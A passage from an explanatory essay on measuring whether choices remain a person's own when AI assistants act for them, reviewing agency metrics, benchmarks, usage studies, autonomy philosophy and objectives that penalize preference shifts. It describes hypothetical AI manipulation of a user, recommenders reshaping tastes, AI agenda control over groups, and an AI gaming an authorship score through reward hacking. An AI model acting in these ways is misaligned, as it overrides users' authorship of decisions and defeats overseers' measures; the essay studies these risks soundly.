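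The penalty is supposed to account for this, but the 2023 formula calculates it only from what remains of each goal. The second goal adds to the penalty because it still has a value of 1, but destroying the third adds nothing because its value is then 0. With a penalty weight of 4, the assistant's action scores 13 − 4 = 9, which is worse than leaving her alone. But the assistant could raise the score to 12 by also destroying the second goal, which would leave values of 12, 0 and 0 and no penalty.

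The 2024 paper describes its definition as focusing on explicit, forward-looking evaluations of agency. Looking further ahead doesn't fix the penalty by itself, because a goal with a forecast value of 0 still adds nothing. A simple fix would be to make the penalty proportional to the amount lost. Dana's second and third goals lost 2 each, so with a weight of 4 the score would be 13 − 16 = −3, and destroying the second goal too would lower it to −8. The weight still matters, because the original action would score above 10 with any weight below 0.75.

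A penalty for losses would also apply when Dana sells her house because she wants to, since she loses the goal of living there. To avoid this, the assistant would have to distinguish goals she gave up from goals somebody took from her, so it would need to know who authored the loss.

### Who can settle a group's decision

Groups make many important decisions, and a group can lose control of them even if each member can still do everything they could before. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, analyses this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle the outcome if they agree. It is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

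One proposal is to track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who is in them. Suppose five people sit on a housing committee that decides by majority. Any three of them form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AIs replace some of the people, some of those coalitions will include AIs.

| Seats held by AIs | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
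|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AIs on the committee, people still hold 60% of the seats, but only one of the ten minimal coalitions consists entirely of people. Unless the three remaining humans all agree, a majority needs at least one AI's vote. As AIs take first one seat and then two, the human share of seats falls steadily from 100% to 80% to 60%, while the number of all-human minimal coalitions falls from ten to four to one. The size of a minimal coalition stays at three throughout, so tracking only size would miss the change.

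Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which AI reduces human agency. The first is human disenfranchisement, where fewer people take part in the decision. If a five-person committee automates two members' work and abolishes their seats, any two of the remaining three people can settle a vote. Every minimal coalition is still all human, but it has two people instead of three. Another route is AI enfranchisement, which gives AIs their own decision-making power. If two AIs join the original five people, a majority takes four votes, and five of the 35 minimal coalitions are all human.

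The remaining route is agenda control, in which AI systems shape which options people consider. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, calls this the subtlest of the three routes because people don't know about the options that an AI has excluded. The five humans on the committee might keep all their seats while an AI draws up the shortlist. If we count only the voters, all ten minimal coalitions are still human. But three votes can't approve a proposal that the AI has left off the shortlist. If we count the AI as a participant, every coalition that could get that proposal adopted has to include the AI. The metrics can therefore detect agenda control only if somebody has already noticed that the AI's filtering is part of the decision.

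In Dana's sale, the coalition test makes Dana decisive by herself in the order case and the assistant decisive by itself in the backup, switch and mind reader cases. In the menu and rubber-stamp cases, a sale needs both of them, since the assistant has to propose it and Dana has to accept it or let it through. These results are mostly sensible, but the test counts Dana's unread notice as much as a considered vote. It also makes her decisive by herself in the persuasion case, because it takes her vote as given.

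### The end state and the way back

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a group is from this state. But whether a group has reached it depends on how concentrated power is, not on whether people hold that power. Dana has reached it if she lives alone and makes all her own decisions. A committee of five AIs that decides by majority has not, because it has ten minimal coalitions, even though no human has any say. The distance to the end state is therefore informative only alongside a record of who is in the coalitions.

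Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to recover from such a state. The AIs in control would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AIs from many connected institutions would be expensive and complicated. The coalition arithmetic includes none of these obstacles, so in theory the housing committee could restore its ten all-human coalitions by voting to take back two seats.

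For this reason, Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. They suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. A minimum number of seats would be easy to check, but at least three of five seats would have to be human to guarantee that an all-human coalition could form a majority.

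RAND is developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux would look for trends in how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. But override rates are hard to interpret. If Dana rejected 10% of her assistant's proposals last year and rejects 1% now, she may have stopped reading them, or they may have improved.

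### Testing how assistants respond

Coalition metrics need information about who decides what, which organisations may not record. An AI model's behaviour is easier to test. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. It runs 500 tests on 25 language models for each of six ways an assistant might support that agency.

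GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, grouped them by similarity into 500 clusters, and used the most central message from each. Another model, o3, graded the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost points for each listed fault. In the learning tests, for example, a reply that gave away the complete solution lost seven.

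| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Makes a request that leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
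| Encourage learning | Asks for help with a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to become, say, a partner or a financial adviser | 33.0% |

When users asked for a decision about their lives, the typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. In the learning tests, the typical reply explained every step and then gave the answer, even though the user had asked not to be told it.

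Scores varied considerably between developers. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1%. xAI's models scored 52.0% on that behaviour but only 17.8% on deferring important decisions. Scores didn't reliably improve with newer models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94% on social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but a fall that large is good evidence that agency support doesn't automatically come with greater ability.

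To check the grading, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the AI grader, o3, had an agreement of 0.58 with the average human score. A single person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. So o3 was closer to the consensus than individual people were, but people apparently disagree a lot about which replies support a user's agency.

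Some of that disagreement is about what agency requires. Suppose Dana writes, "Decide whether I should sell, and I'll do it." A model that hands the question back to her scores well, and any decision about the house is still hers. But she had decided to delegate, and handing the question back overrides that decision. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their six behaviours rest on contestable assumptions like this one, and that an experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question.

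Sturgeon and colleagues also say that developers shouldn't use the scores as targets. A developer could raise the first score by training a model to question everybody about everything. More fundamentally, the tests measure what an assistant does in a single reply to a simulated person, so they don't show whether real users gain or lose agency. The researchers recommend randomised trials to test whether the behaviours have the effects they expect.

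### Signs of lost agency in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead analysed 1.5 million conversations that real users had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values.

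This definition concerns how things turn out for a person, regardless of what they could have done. In one of the paper's examples, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, they are disempowered in this respect, even though they could have written it themselves. A measure of power would miss this case, but counting it as disempowerment seems right for measuring authorship, since the comment carries their name but doesn't express their view.

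A transcript rarely reveals someone's authentic values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an AI confirming a delusion or a user handing over moral judgments or personal decisions. They compare this with a patient's dependence on a doctor, which can lead to harm but doesn't if the doctor acts as the patient would want. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

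| Type of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

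In cases of distorted action, users typically sent a partner, former partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, and then regretted it. Some directly denied authorship, saying "it wasn't me", even though they had chosen to send the message and could have written something else. Nearly every measure of causation or dependence would attribute the message to them.

Regret is an unreliable sign, though. Most users who adopted false beliefs with the AI's encouragement kept believing them, and someone whose values had changed might never feel regret. People can also regret a message they wrote without help. Because the researchers saw each conversation separately, they couldn't tell what users did afterwards, and they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

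The ratings also have some error, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim high precision. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it allows a "moderate" conversation to be rated "severe". Small errors matter when the outcome is this rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting someone's beliefs, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

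To look for a trend, they rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. They couldn't identify the cause. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving feedback. Anthropic also released new models around that time, but the rise was gradual, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

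Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they showed signs of having actually adopted false beliefs, but not when they showed signs of having acted against their values. Approval is therefore a poor measure of agency, at least in the short term. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering users. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest did not much change how often replies were disempowering.

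Two of the four researchers are from Anthropic. The data came from the company's own product, so other developers' assistants may have different effects. Anthropic has since run a pilot in which three outside research institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage data, using the same privacy-preserving tool.

### When heavy use is not a loss

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online essay, objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish between empowering and disempowering uses of AI. For example, if everybody used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered, and many would be pleased that it was doing so much useful work.

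Coding shows why the amount of AI use is a poor measure of human agency. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, now average 20 hours a week with it. Some of them may be building programs they could never have written alone. Boudreaux says AI has likewise let him create apps and simulations. But he writes down his own ideas before asking a model, because he worries that he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him.

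Suppose Dana's assistant answered 10% of her mail two years ago and answers 95% now. By Mitelut and colleagues' measure, her agency has grown if the time she saves lets her attain more valuable goals, and has shrunk if she can no longer manage her affairs. That seems like the right question, but the answer depends on how somebody values her goals, and the plain sum of those values could let a large gain at work offset the loss of her friendships.

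The coalition metrics are more likely to treat delegation as a loss. If the assistant now handles most of Dana's correspondence, a record of who decides each reply would show her in very few decisive coalitions. If we instead ask who decides how her mail gets handled, she is still decisive, as long as she can change the arrangement whenever she likes. Both descriptions are accurate, so an audit has to specify which level of decision it covers.

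HumanAgencyBench avoids the objection because it doesn't measure how much people use AI. An assistant gets the same score whether Dana writes to it once a year or fifty times a day, so the score can't show whether fifty messages a day have made her dependent on the assistant.

Sharma and colleagues answer the objection most directly, saying that deferring to an AI, changing one's behaviour and losing a skill aren't disempowering in themselves. Someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is no worse off in their sense. Their results fit this distinction, since software development made up about 40% of conversations but had one of the lowest rates of concern. Anthropic likewise describes AI's influence on people's personal lives as helpful in the vast majority of cases. But the objection still partly applies to the measure of *potential*, because a user who hands over many decisions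 in many areas of life is rated "severe" for action distortion even if every decision suits them.

More use is therefore a reason to investigate rather than evidence of a loss. The online essay suggests interviewing people about how they use AI, asking whether they feel disempowered, and testing how well they can predict what a system will do. It also suggests planting bad proposals to check for rubber-stamping. The same kind of test could show how often Dana would use her veto. If she catches the bad proposals, her low override rate probably reflects a good assistant. A reply to the essay warns that such tests mostly catch failures that somebody expected. An overseer may also spot a problem but not act, for example out of fear of liability.

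Planted proposals test whether Dana is paying attention, but not whether she could manage without the assistant. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk by a member of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, recommends measuring how fast people's skills decay when they rely on AI and how easily they can take back control. Dana could answer her own mail for one week each year and record how long it takes and what goes wrong. The results could be very different for two people who both delegate 95% of their mail.

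## Whether the choice was the person's own

For two months, Dana's assistant puts every burglary in her district at the top of her news and brings up moving whenever she is tired, until she wants to sell her house. In this persuasion case, if P is the assistant's campaign, W is her wish to sell, D is her order and S is the sale, then W = P, D = W and S = D. Most of the measures so far give this case the same score as the order case.

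They do so because they take her choice as given. To test whether the sale depended on her wish, we replace W = P with W = 0 and solve again. But W = P is the only equation that includes the campaign, so replacing it removes the campaign's influence on her wish, which is our reason to doubt that the sale was hers. If we test her order instead, we replace D = W, which cuts the order off from everything that came before it.

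Value dependence and non-obstruction can give the persuasion case a lower score, but only by judging the outcome by Dana's original wish. Suppose the assistant had instead shown her a surveyor's report that the foundations were sinking, and she had changed her mind because of it. If P stands for passing on the report, the equations and the values are the same as before. A measure that uses only these must give both sales the same score, although most people would say the sale was her own choice after the survey and doubt that it was after the persuasion campaign.

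### Endorsing one's own desires

Frankfurt, who used the story of Black and Jones to argue against the idea that responsibility requires alternatives, proposed in 1971 that free action depends on how a person's desires relate to each other. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will.

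Course notes from Pomona College explain the idea with Frankfurt's examples of addicts. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wants a different desire to win, so he acts against his will. A willing addict couldn't stop either, but he is glad to be moved by his craving, and Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will. Later writers adopted Frankfurt's account of free will as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

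If Dana wishes the burglary stories didn't affect her, this test correctly classifies the sale as not fully hers. But the assistant could also spend the two months praising people who own little and move often, until she wants to be that kind of person. She would then endorse her wish to sell and pass the test, even though the assistant had manipulated her more thoroughly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general objection that manipulation can taint people's judgments about their desires as easily as the desires themselves. Adding a third level of desire to check the second doesn't solve the problem, because manipulation can taint the third level too.

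Frankfurt came close to raising this issue. He wrote that a person feels a lack of freedom when he realises that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". In Dana's case, the match is the assistant's doing. But Frankfurt's account places no condition on where the match came from, since the willing addict acts of his own free will however he came to be glad of his craving.

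Requiring endorsement can also be too strict. Dana might sell because of her impatience, a trait she dislikes in herself, and the sale would still be her own doing.

### Independence and personal history

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin added a condition about how people come to endorse their desires. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) describes his two requirements. Authenticity means that people identify with their desires after critical reflection, and procedural independence means that nothing has influenced this process in a way that makes it "in some way alien to the individual". Dworkin later dropped the explicit requirement that people identify with their desires and required only that they be able to ask whether they do, which resolves the problem of the impatient sale.

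Procedural independence is the right kind of condition for the persuasion case, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. Dworkin described the task as separating influences that subvert people's powers of reflection from those that improve them. Somebody still has to decide that two months of burglary stories subvert those powers and a surveyor's report improves them. Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still aren't autonomous.

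The condition suits an AI's objective in one way, because it places no limits on what people choose. Dana's decision to let her brother run her affairs could be autonomous. Some philosophers want to add a requirement of substantive independence, which would exclude choices that put a person under somebody else's control. The assistant would then again have to judge how Dana ought to live.

John Christman's account looks at the history of a desire. Two people could have identical desires today, and identical attitudes to them, although one got there through years of thought and the other through brainwashing last night. No measure that examines only their present states of mind can tell them apart. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

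- they did not resist its development when they paid attention to the process, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance;
- the reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

This is the easiest of the three accounts to turn into a test. We could give Dana a full record of what the assistant showed her, when, and why, and see whether she objects. She would probably be furious about the burglary stories and grateful for the survey.

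| Account | Campaign changes only her wish | Campaign also changes what she approves of | Assistant shows her the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Not hers if she dislikes the wish | Hers | Hers |
| Procedural independence | Not hers if the campaign subverted her reflection | Not hers, on the same condition | Hers |
| History | Not hers if she would object to the record | Depends on whether we ask the old Dana or the new one | Hers, unless she objects to being told |

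The test is harder to apply when the campaign has changed Dana's standards too. She might read the record and thank the assistant for changing her mind. This is plausible, since Sharma and colleagues found that most users who adopted false beliefs with an AI's encouragement kept believing them. We could ask what Dana would have thought before the campaign, but she might also have objected to the survey then, because she didn't want to hear about the foundations.

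Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, concedes that tests of what somebody would have done are "notoriously problematic", because irrelevant accidents can affect the answer. He also notes that people can love a skill but hate how they acquired it, like a pianist who loathed their teacher's methods. Similarly, Dana might resent the assistant's nagging about the survey and still be sure she wants to sell.

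### Pereboom's manipulation cases

All these accounts assume that we can tell ordinary influence from control. The philosopher Derk Pereboom challenges this assumption with four versions of a story in which Professor Plum murders White for selfish reasons:

- **Remote control.** Neuroscientists act directly on Plum's brain to make him reason selfishly.
- **Programming.** Neuroscientists created Plum and designed him from the start so that he often reasons selfishly.
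- **Upbringing.** Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- **Ordinary life.** Nobody manipulated Plum, but earlier causes determined everything he does.

In every version, Plum approves of the desire that moves him, no irresistible urge compels him, and he would have acted differently if his reasons had been different. Pereboom thinks Plum plainly isn't to blame when he is controlled remotely. He then argues that no difference between one version and the next is big enough to make Plum blameworthy, so if determinism is true, Plum isn't to blame in ordinary life either.

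Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine their acts, have two main replies. One, from Michael McKenna, reverses the argument. He says we have no clear reason to excuse the ordinary Plum, so if the versions are alike in every way that matters, we have no clear reason to excuse the manipulated one either. The other reply looks for a difference between the versions. Some compatibilists say responsibility requires a suitable history, in which people gradually make a way of reasoning their own. Others suggest the difference is that other agents are responsible for what the manipulated Plum does. Pereboom answers that if a machine with no designer had produced the same brain states by accident, Plum would be no more to blame.

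That answer may be right about blame, but I don't think it applies to authorship. If a hailstorm frightened Dana into selling her house, no other agent would have a claim to authorship of the decision, but her assistant would have one if it frightened her into selling because it was built to sell houses. Whether another agent was aiming at the result matters to who authored it, even if it doesn't affect how much blame Dana deserves.

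Pereboom's series of cases still makes it hard to draw a line. An assistant that selects someone's news for two months influences them less directly than remote control would, but more deliberately than most upbringings do, and it could select a little less, or for a little less time. So a formula for authentic choice probably has to treat authenticity as a matter of degree.

### Whether the wish follows the facts

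According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who define autonomy by competence instead of endorsement emphasise the general capacity to respond to reasons. This suggests a way to distinguish the survey from the campaign with the tools we already have. Let F be 1 if the facts favour selling and 0 if they don't. The assistant shares the survey only if the foundations are sinking, so P = F. It runs the campaign whatever the facts are, so P = 1. In both versions W = P.

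Changing F to 0 removes her wish to sell in the survey version but not in the campaign version. The dependence of her wish on the facts is 1 after the survey and 0 after the campaign, so in this simple model a formula can distinguish a choice the AI informed from one the AI made.

The same measure can detect a campaign that contains no lies. Suppose ten facts bear on the sale, each equally likely to favour selling or keeping. If Dana knew all ten, she would want to sell when at least six favoured it, which happens 38% of the time. But the assistant shows her only three facts, all in favour of selling, whenever it can find three. It can do so 95% of the time, and Dana then wants to sell. She always wants to sell when at least six facts favour it, but she also wants to sell 91% of the time otherwise. The measured dependence of her wish on the balance of facts is the difference between these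 two probabilities, which is only 0.09.

But somebody has to list the facts and say whether each one is a reason to sell or to stay, which depends on what Dana cares about. A noisy school next door might make one owner want to sell and another want to stay. Some wishes also depend more on taste than on facts, and she may simply be bored with the garden. And if the assistant ran its campaign only when burglaries really were rising, her wish would follow the facts perfectly, even though the assistant had produced it by catching her when she was tired.

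### Comparing her values with those under an inactive AI

Another approach is to compare what Dana values now with what she would have valued under the null policy. Harms needed something like this because local power is indifferent to whether an AI changes what a person wants. The larger objective, which Harms withdrew, was:

score = increase in the person's power × similarity

Similarity is 1 if the AI leaves the probabilities of the person's possible values as they would be under the null policy, and approaches 0 as the two sets of probabilities stop overlapping. One function Harms suggests is e^(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

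Suppose Dana would have a 0.1 probability of wanting to sell under the null policy, and the campaign raises it to 0.9. Then:

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

The similarity is e^(−1.76), or 0.17, so the campaign lowers the assistant's score by 83%. But if showing her the survey also raises the probability to 0.9, it lowers the score by the same amount. Harms saw this problem from the start and admitted that the term would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

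Wei Dai, who has written about AI alignment for many years, objected that the term also stops an AI from defending people against other manipulators, perhaps even when they ask for help. Suppose a property developer is about to run the burglary campaign, and the assistant can block it. The probability that Dana comes to want to sell is 0.9 if the assistant does nothing and 0.1 if it blocks the campaign. The similarity is again 0.17, so protecting her lowers the assistant's score as much as manipulating her did. Harms agreed, and added that such an AI might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have influenced them. For example, if Dana's mail filter stopped the developer's messages, the assistant could restore its score by sending her similar ones.

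The null policy is also hard to imagine over a long period. Harms points out that people would probably switch off an AI that did nothing and build another one. If the replacement would have changed their values, the original AI has a reason to change them in the same way.

Harms replied to Wei Dai by shortening the period the comparison covers. Suppose the AI has a tiny chance each minute, say 1 in 10³⁰, of freezing for that minute. We compare the person's values with what they would be if the AI had just frozen, rather than if it had never acted. Building a wall against the developer's messages hardly changes what Dana values this minute, so the assistant can build it when she asks. A single philosophy lesson also changes her values little in a minute.

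Unfortunately, the short comparison also allows gradual manipulation. It allows teaching and protection because small changes hardly affect it, and a campaign of manipulation can consist entirely of small changes. Suppose the assistant raises the probability that Dana wants to sell by 0.01 a day for 80 days, and we compare each day only with a freeze on that day. Every day's similarity is above 0.999, and even the product of all 80 is about 0.98, compared with 0.17 for the same change made at once.

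A reader of the proposal suggested that each instruction should carry an approved amount of influence. If Dana says "teach me about philosophy", she accepts the influence such teaching usually has, and the assistant should avoid having much more or much less. Harms liked the idea but worried that an AI could use up the approved amount in a strange way, such as by letting a propagandist influence the person in exchange for resources. The assistant would need to know what kind of influence is normal for the task, as well as how much.

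### Penalizing shifts in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a comparison that they could actually compute. A system that recommends videos or articles can get more engagement by giving users tastes that are easier to satisfy. To predict this before anyone deploys a new system, the researchers train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. They then value each item the user picks in three ways:

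score = value by current tastes + ν₁ × value by initial tastes + ν₂ × value by natural tastes

Natural tastes are those the user would have developed if the system had recommended items at random. Carroll and colleagues would have preferred to compare with a user who could see and consider everything available, but no data on such a user can exist. They set the weights ν₁ and ν₂ to 1.

They tested the method on simulated users. Some of the systems planned ahead, while others considered only the next recommendation.

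| System | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system that planned ahead got the most engagement by giving users things their earlier selves would have slightly disliked. The penalty reversed this and reduced the system's engagement by about 30%. But the researchers trained the penalized systems to increase these same quantities, so the improvement shows that the training worked and is weaker evidence that anyone was less manipulated.

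The method also depends on the learned model of users. When the researchers trained an unpenalized system inside that model, the model estimated the system's total across the three values at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. The model still ranked the systems correctly, but it greatly overestimated the total for the one that shifted tastes most.

Designers have to choose the baselines and weights, and assume a rule for how tastes produce choices. Carroll and colleagues also had to decide how the simulated users' tastes would change. They borrowed a model from economics in which people partly choose their new tastes, moving towards ones they expect to be easy to satisfy. So even these simulated users played some part in changing their own tastes, which the penalty cannot account for.

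Suppose selling is worth −6 to Dana compared with keeping the house, and would be worth −4 after two months of randomly selected news. The burglary campaign would make it worth 8. With weights of 1, persuading her and selling scores 8 − 6 − 4 = −2, while leaving her alone and keeping the house scores 0, so the assistant leaves her alone. If the survey would change her values by the same amounts, telling her about the foundations and selling also scores −2, so the assistant doesn't tell her. If a stronger campaign would make selling worth 12 to her, persuading her and selling would score 2, and the assistant would run the campaign.

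Carroll and colleagues describe the baselines as a short list of changes they trust, and recommend investigating any system that departs from it. This seems a sensible use of the measure, which they don't present as a detector of manipulation. In 2024, Carroll and others compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Each either permitted influence that seemed undesirable or made the AI too cautious to be much use.

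### Removing the incentive to influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid saying which changes in a person are good. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it, and people's preferences are a typical example. They then calculate the AI's reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action:

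score of an action = the reward if the AI takes that action but the delicate part stays as it would be under the default

In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the person's position is delicate, the agent calculates the short path's reward as if the person were still standing there. That reward is 0, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short path.

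Suppose Dana's assistant gets a reward of 1 if the house sells, and her wish is delicate. The assistant evaluates the burglary campaign with W held at 0. Then D = 0 and S = 0, so the campaign earns no reward and the assistant has no reason to run it.

The assistant also has no reason to show her the survey, because cutting the path from the assistant to her wish removes good influence along with bad. Carey and Everitt make the same point about a related method for getting an AI to accept a shutdown command. That method removes the AI's incentive to influence the human's instruction, but it gives the AI no incentive to inform the human properly.

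A designer could try to model the influence on Dana as two paths, one through what she learns and the other through her fear, and cut only the second. But news that the foundations are sinking ought to frighten her, so cutting that path would also remove legitimate influence. A person has to decide which paths are legitimate before the method can calculate how much influence travels along each.

The result also depends on the rest of the causal graph. If the assistant can send reminders until Dana signs just to make them stop, there is a path to her order that bypasses her wish. The assistant is still rewarded for the reminders unless the designer has included that path in the graph and cut it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to supply the graph, the default action and the list of delicate things, and that deciding what goes on this list is a moral decision. Experiments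 alone generally can't establish effects along particular paths over several steps, so designers also need a simulation or further assumptions.

An AI that has no incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommended articles to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. Their method slowed this drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy but didn't stop it. Some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part, here the users' preferences, is also stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm.

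### Whether the AI intended the change

An incentive to change Dana's wish is closely related to an intention to change it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention to AI systems. Their test is again whether the agent would still have had a reason to act if the outcome had been certain anyway.

Suppose the assistant scores 1 if the house sells and loses 0.1 for running the campaign. Campaigning then scores 0.9 and silence scores 0. If Dana were certain to want to sell anyway, silence would score higher, at 1, so the assistant intended to change her wish. Suppose another assistant instead scores 1 if she knows what the survey found. Silence would score 0 even if she were certain to want to sell, so this assistant intended her to know about the foundations and didn't intend to change her wish.

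This gives the right answer for both the campaign and the survey, and a designer can check it from outside. Ward and colleagues also define intention by how a system's behaviour changes when its circumstances change, and prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that adapts optimally. We could give the assistant a simulated Dana who already wants to sell. If it stops telling her the burglary stories, they were probably meant to change her mind. An honest adviser would still show her the survey, because she needs it to set a price.

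But people also inform each other to change each other's minds. A doctor who shows a smoker a scan of their lungs, hoping they will quit, intends the change, and the decision to quit can still be the smoker's own. The test can also miss manipulation that is only a side effect. An assistant that is rewarded for long conversations might frighten Dana because frightened people keep talking. It would frighten her even if she already wanted to sell, so the test would not distinguish it from the honest adviser.

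## What an AI does when its objective rewards a measure of authorship

Suppose a measure of authorship is wrong about 1 in every 100 house sales. For a researcher studying last year's sales, that is usually accurate enough. But suppose Dana's assistant earns a reward for a high score and could handle her sale in 100 ways. If one of those ways wrongly gets the top score, the assistant will choose it, and the measure will be wrong about her sale.

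Last year's sellers weren't trying to score well, so the measure's errors were spread among them more or less at random. An assistant that searches for high scores also finds cases where the measure gives a high score by mistake. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and they call a measure that stands in for something else a proxy.

### The argument that gaming follows

The argument that an AI will game a measure of authorship has three premises:

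1. The formula differs somewhere from authorship.
2. The AI can bring about situations where they differ.
3. At least one of those situations scores higher than any in which the person really is the author.

If all three are true, an AI that maximizes the score will take control from the person while the score goes up.

It's hard to deny that the measures proposed so far differ from authorship, since nearly all of them give Dana full credit in the persuasion case. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues for the hypothesis that hacking is inevitable when developers compress what people want into a simpler signal and then optimize a capable model against it. A good objection is that a formula can leave things out without doing any harm.

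*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward formula counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never gives a higher score to a result that the owner likes less. If it counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms. The paper calls a formula hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from the true goal.

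### When no AI could game the formula

The otherwise harmless formula can cause harm once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else scores 0.6. A robot that cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores only 0.5, even though it is worth 1.5 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an AI can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, an unhackable formula must either rank every policy exactly as the true goal does or give every policy the same score. This remains true if we consider only policies with nearly the best score, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

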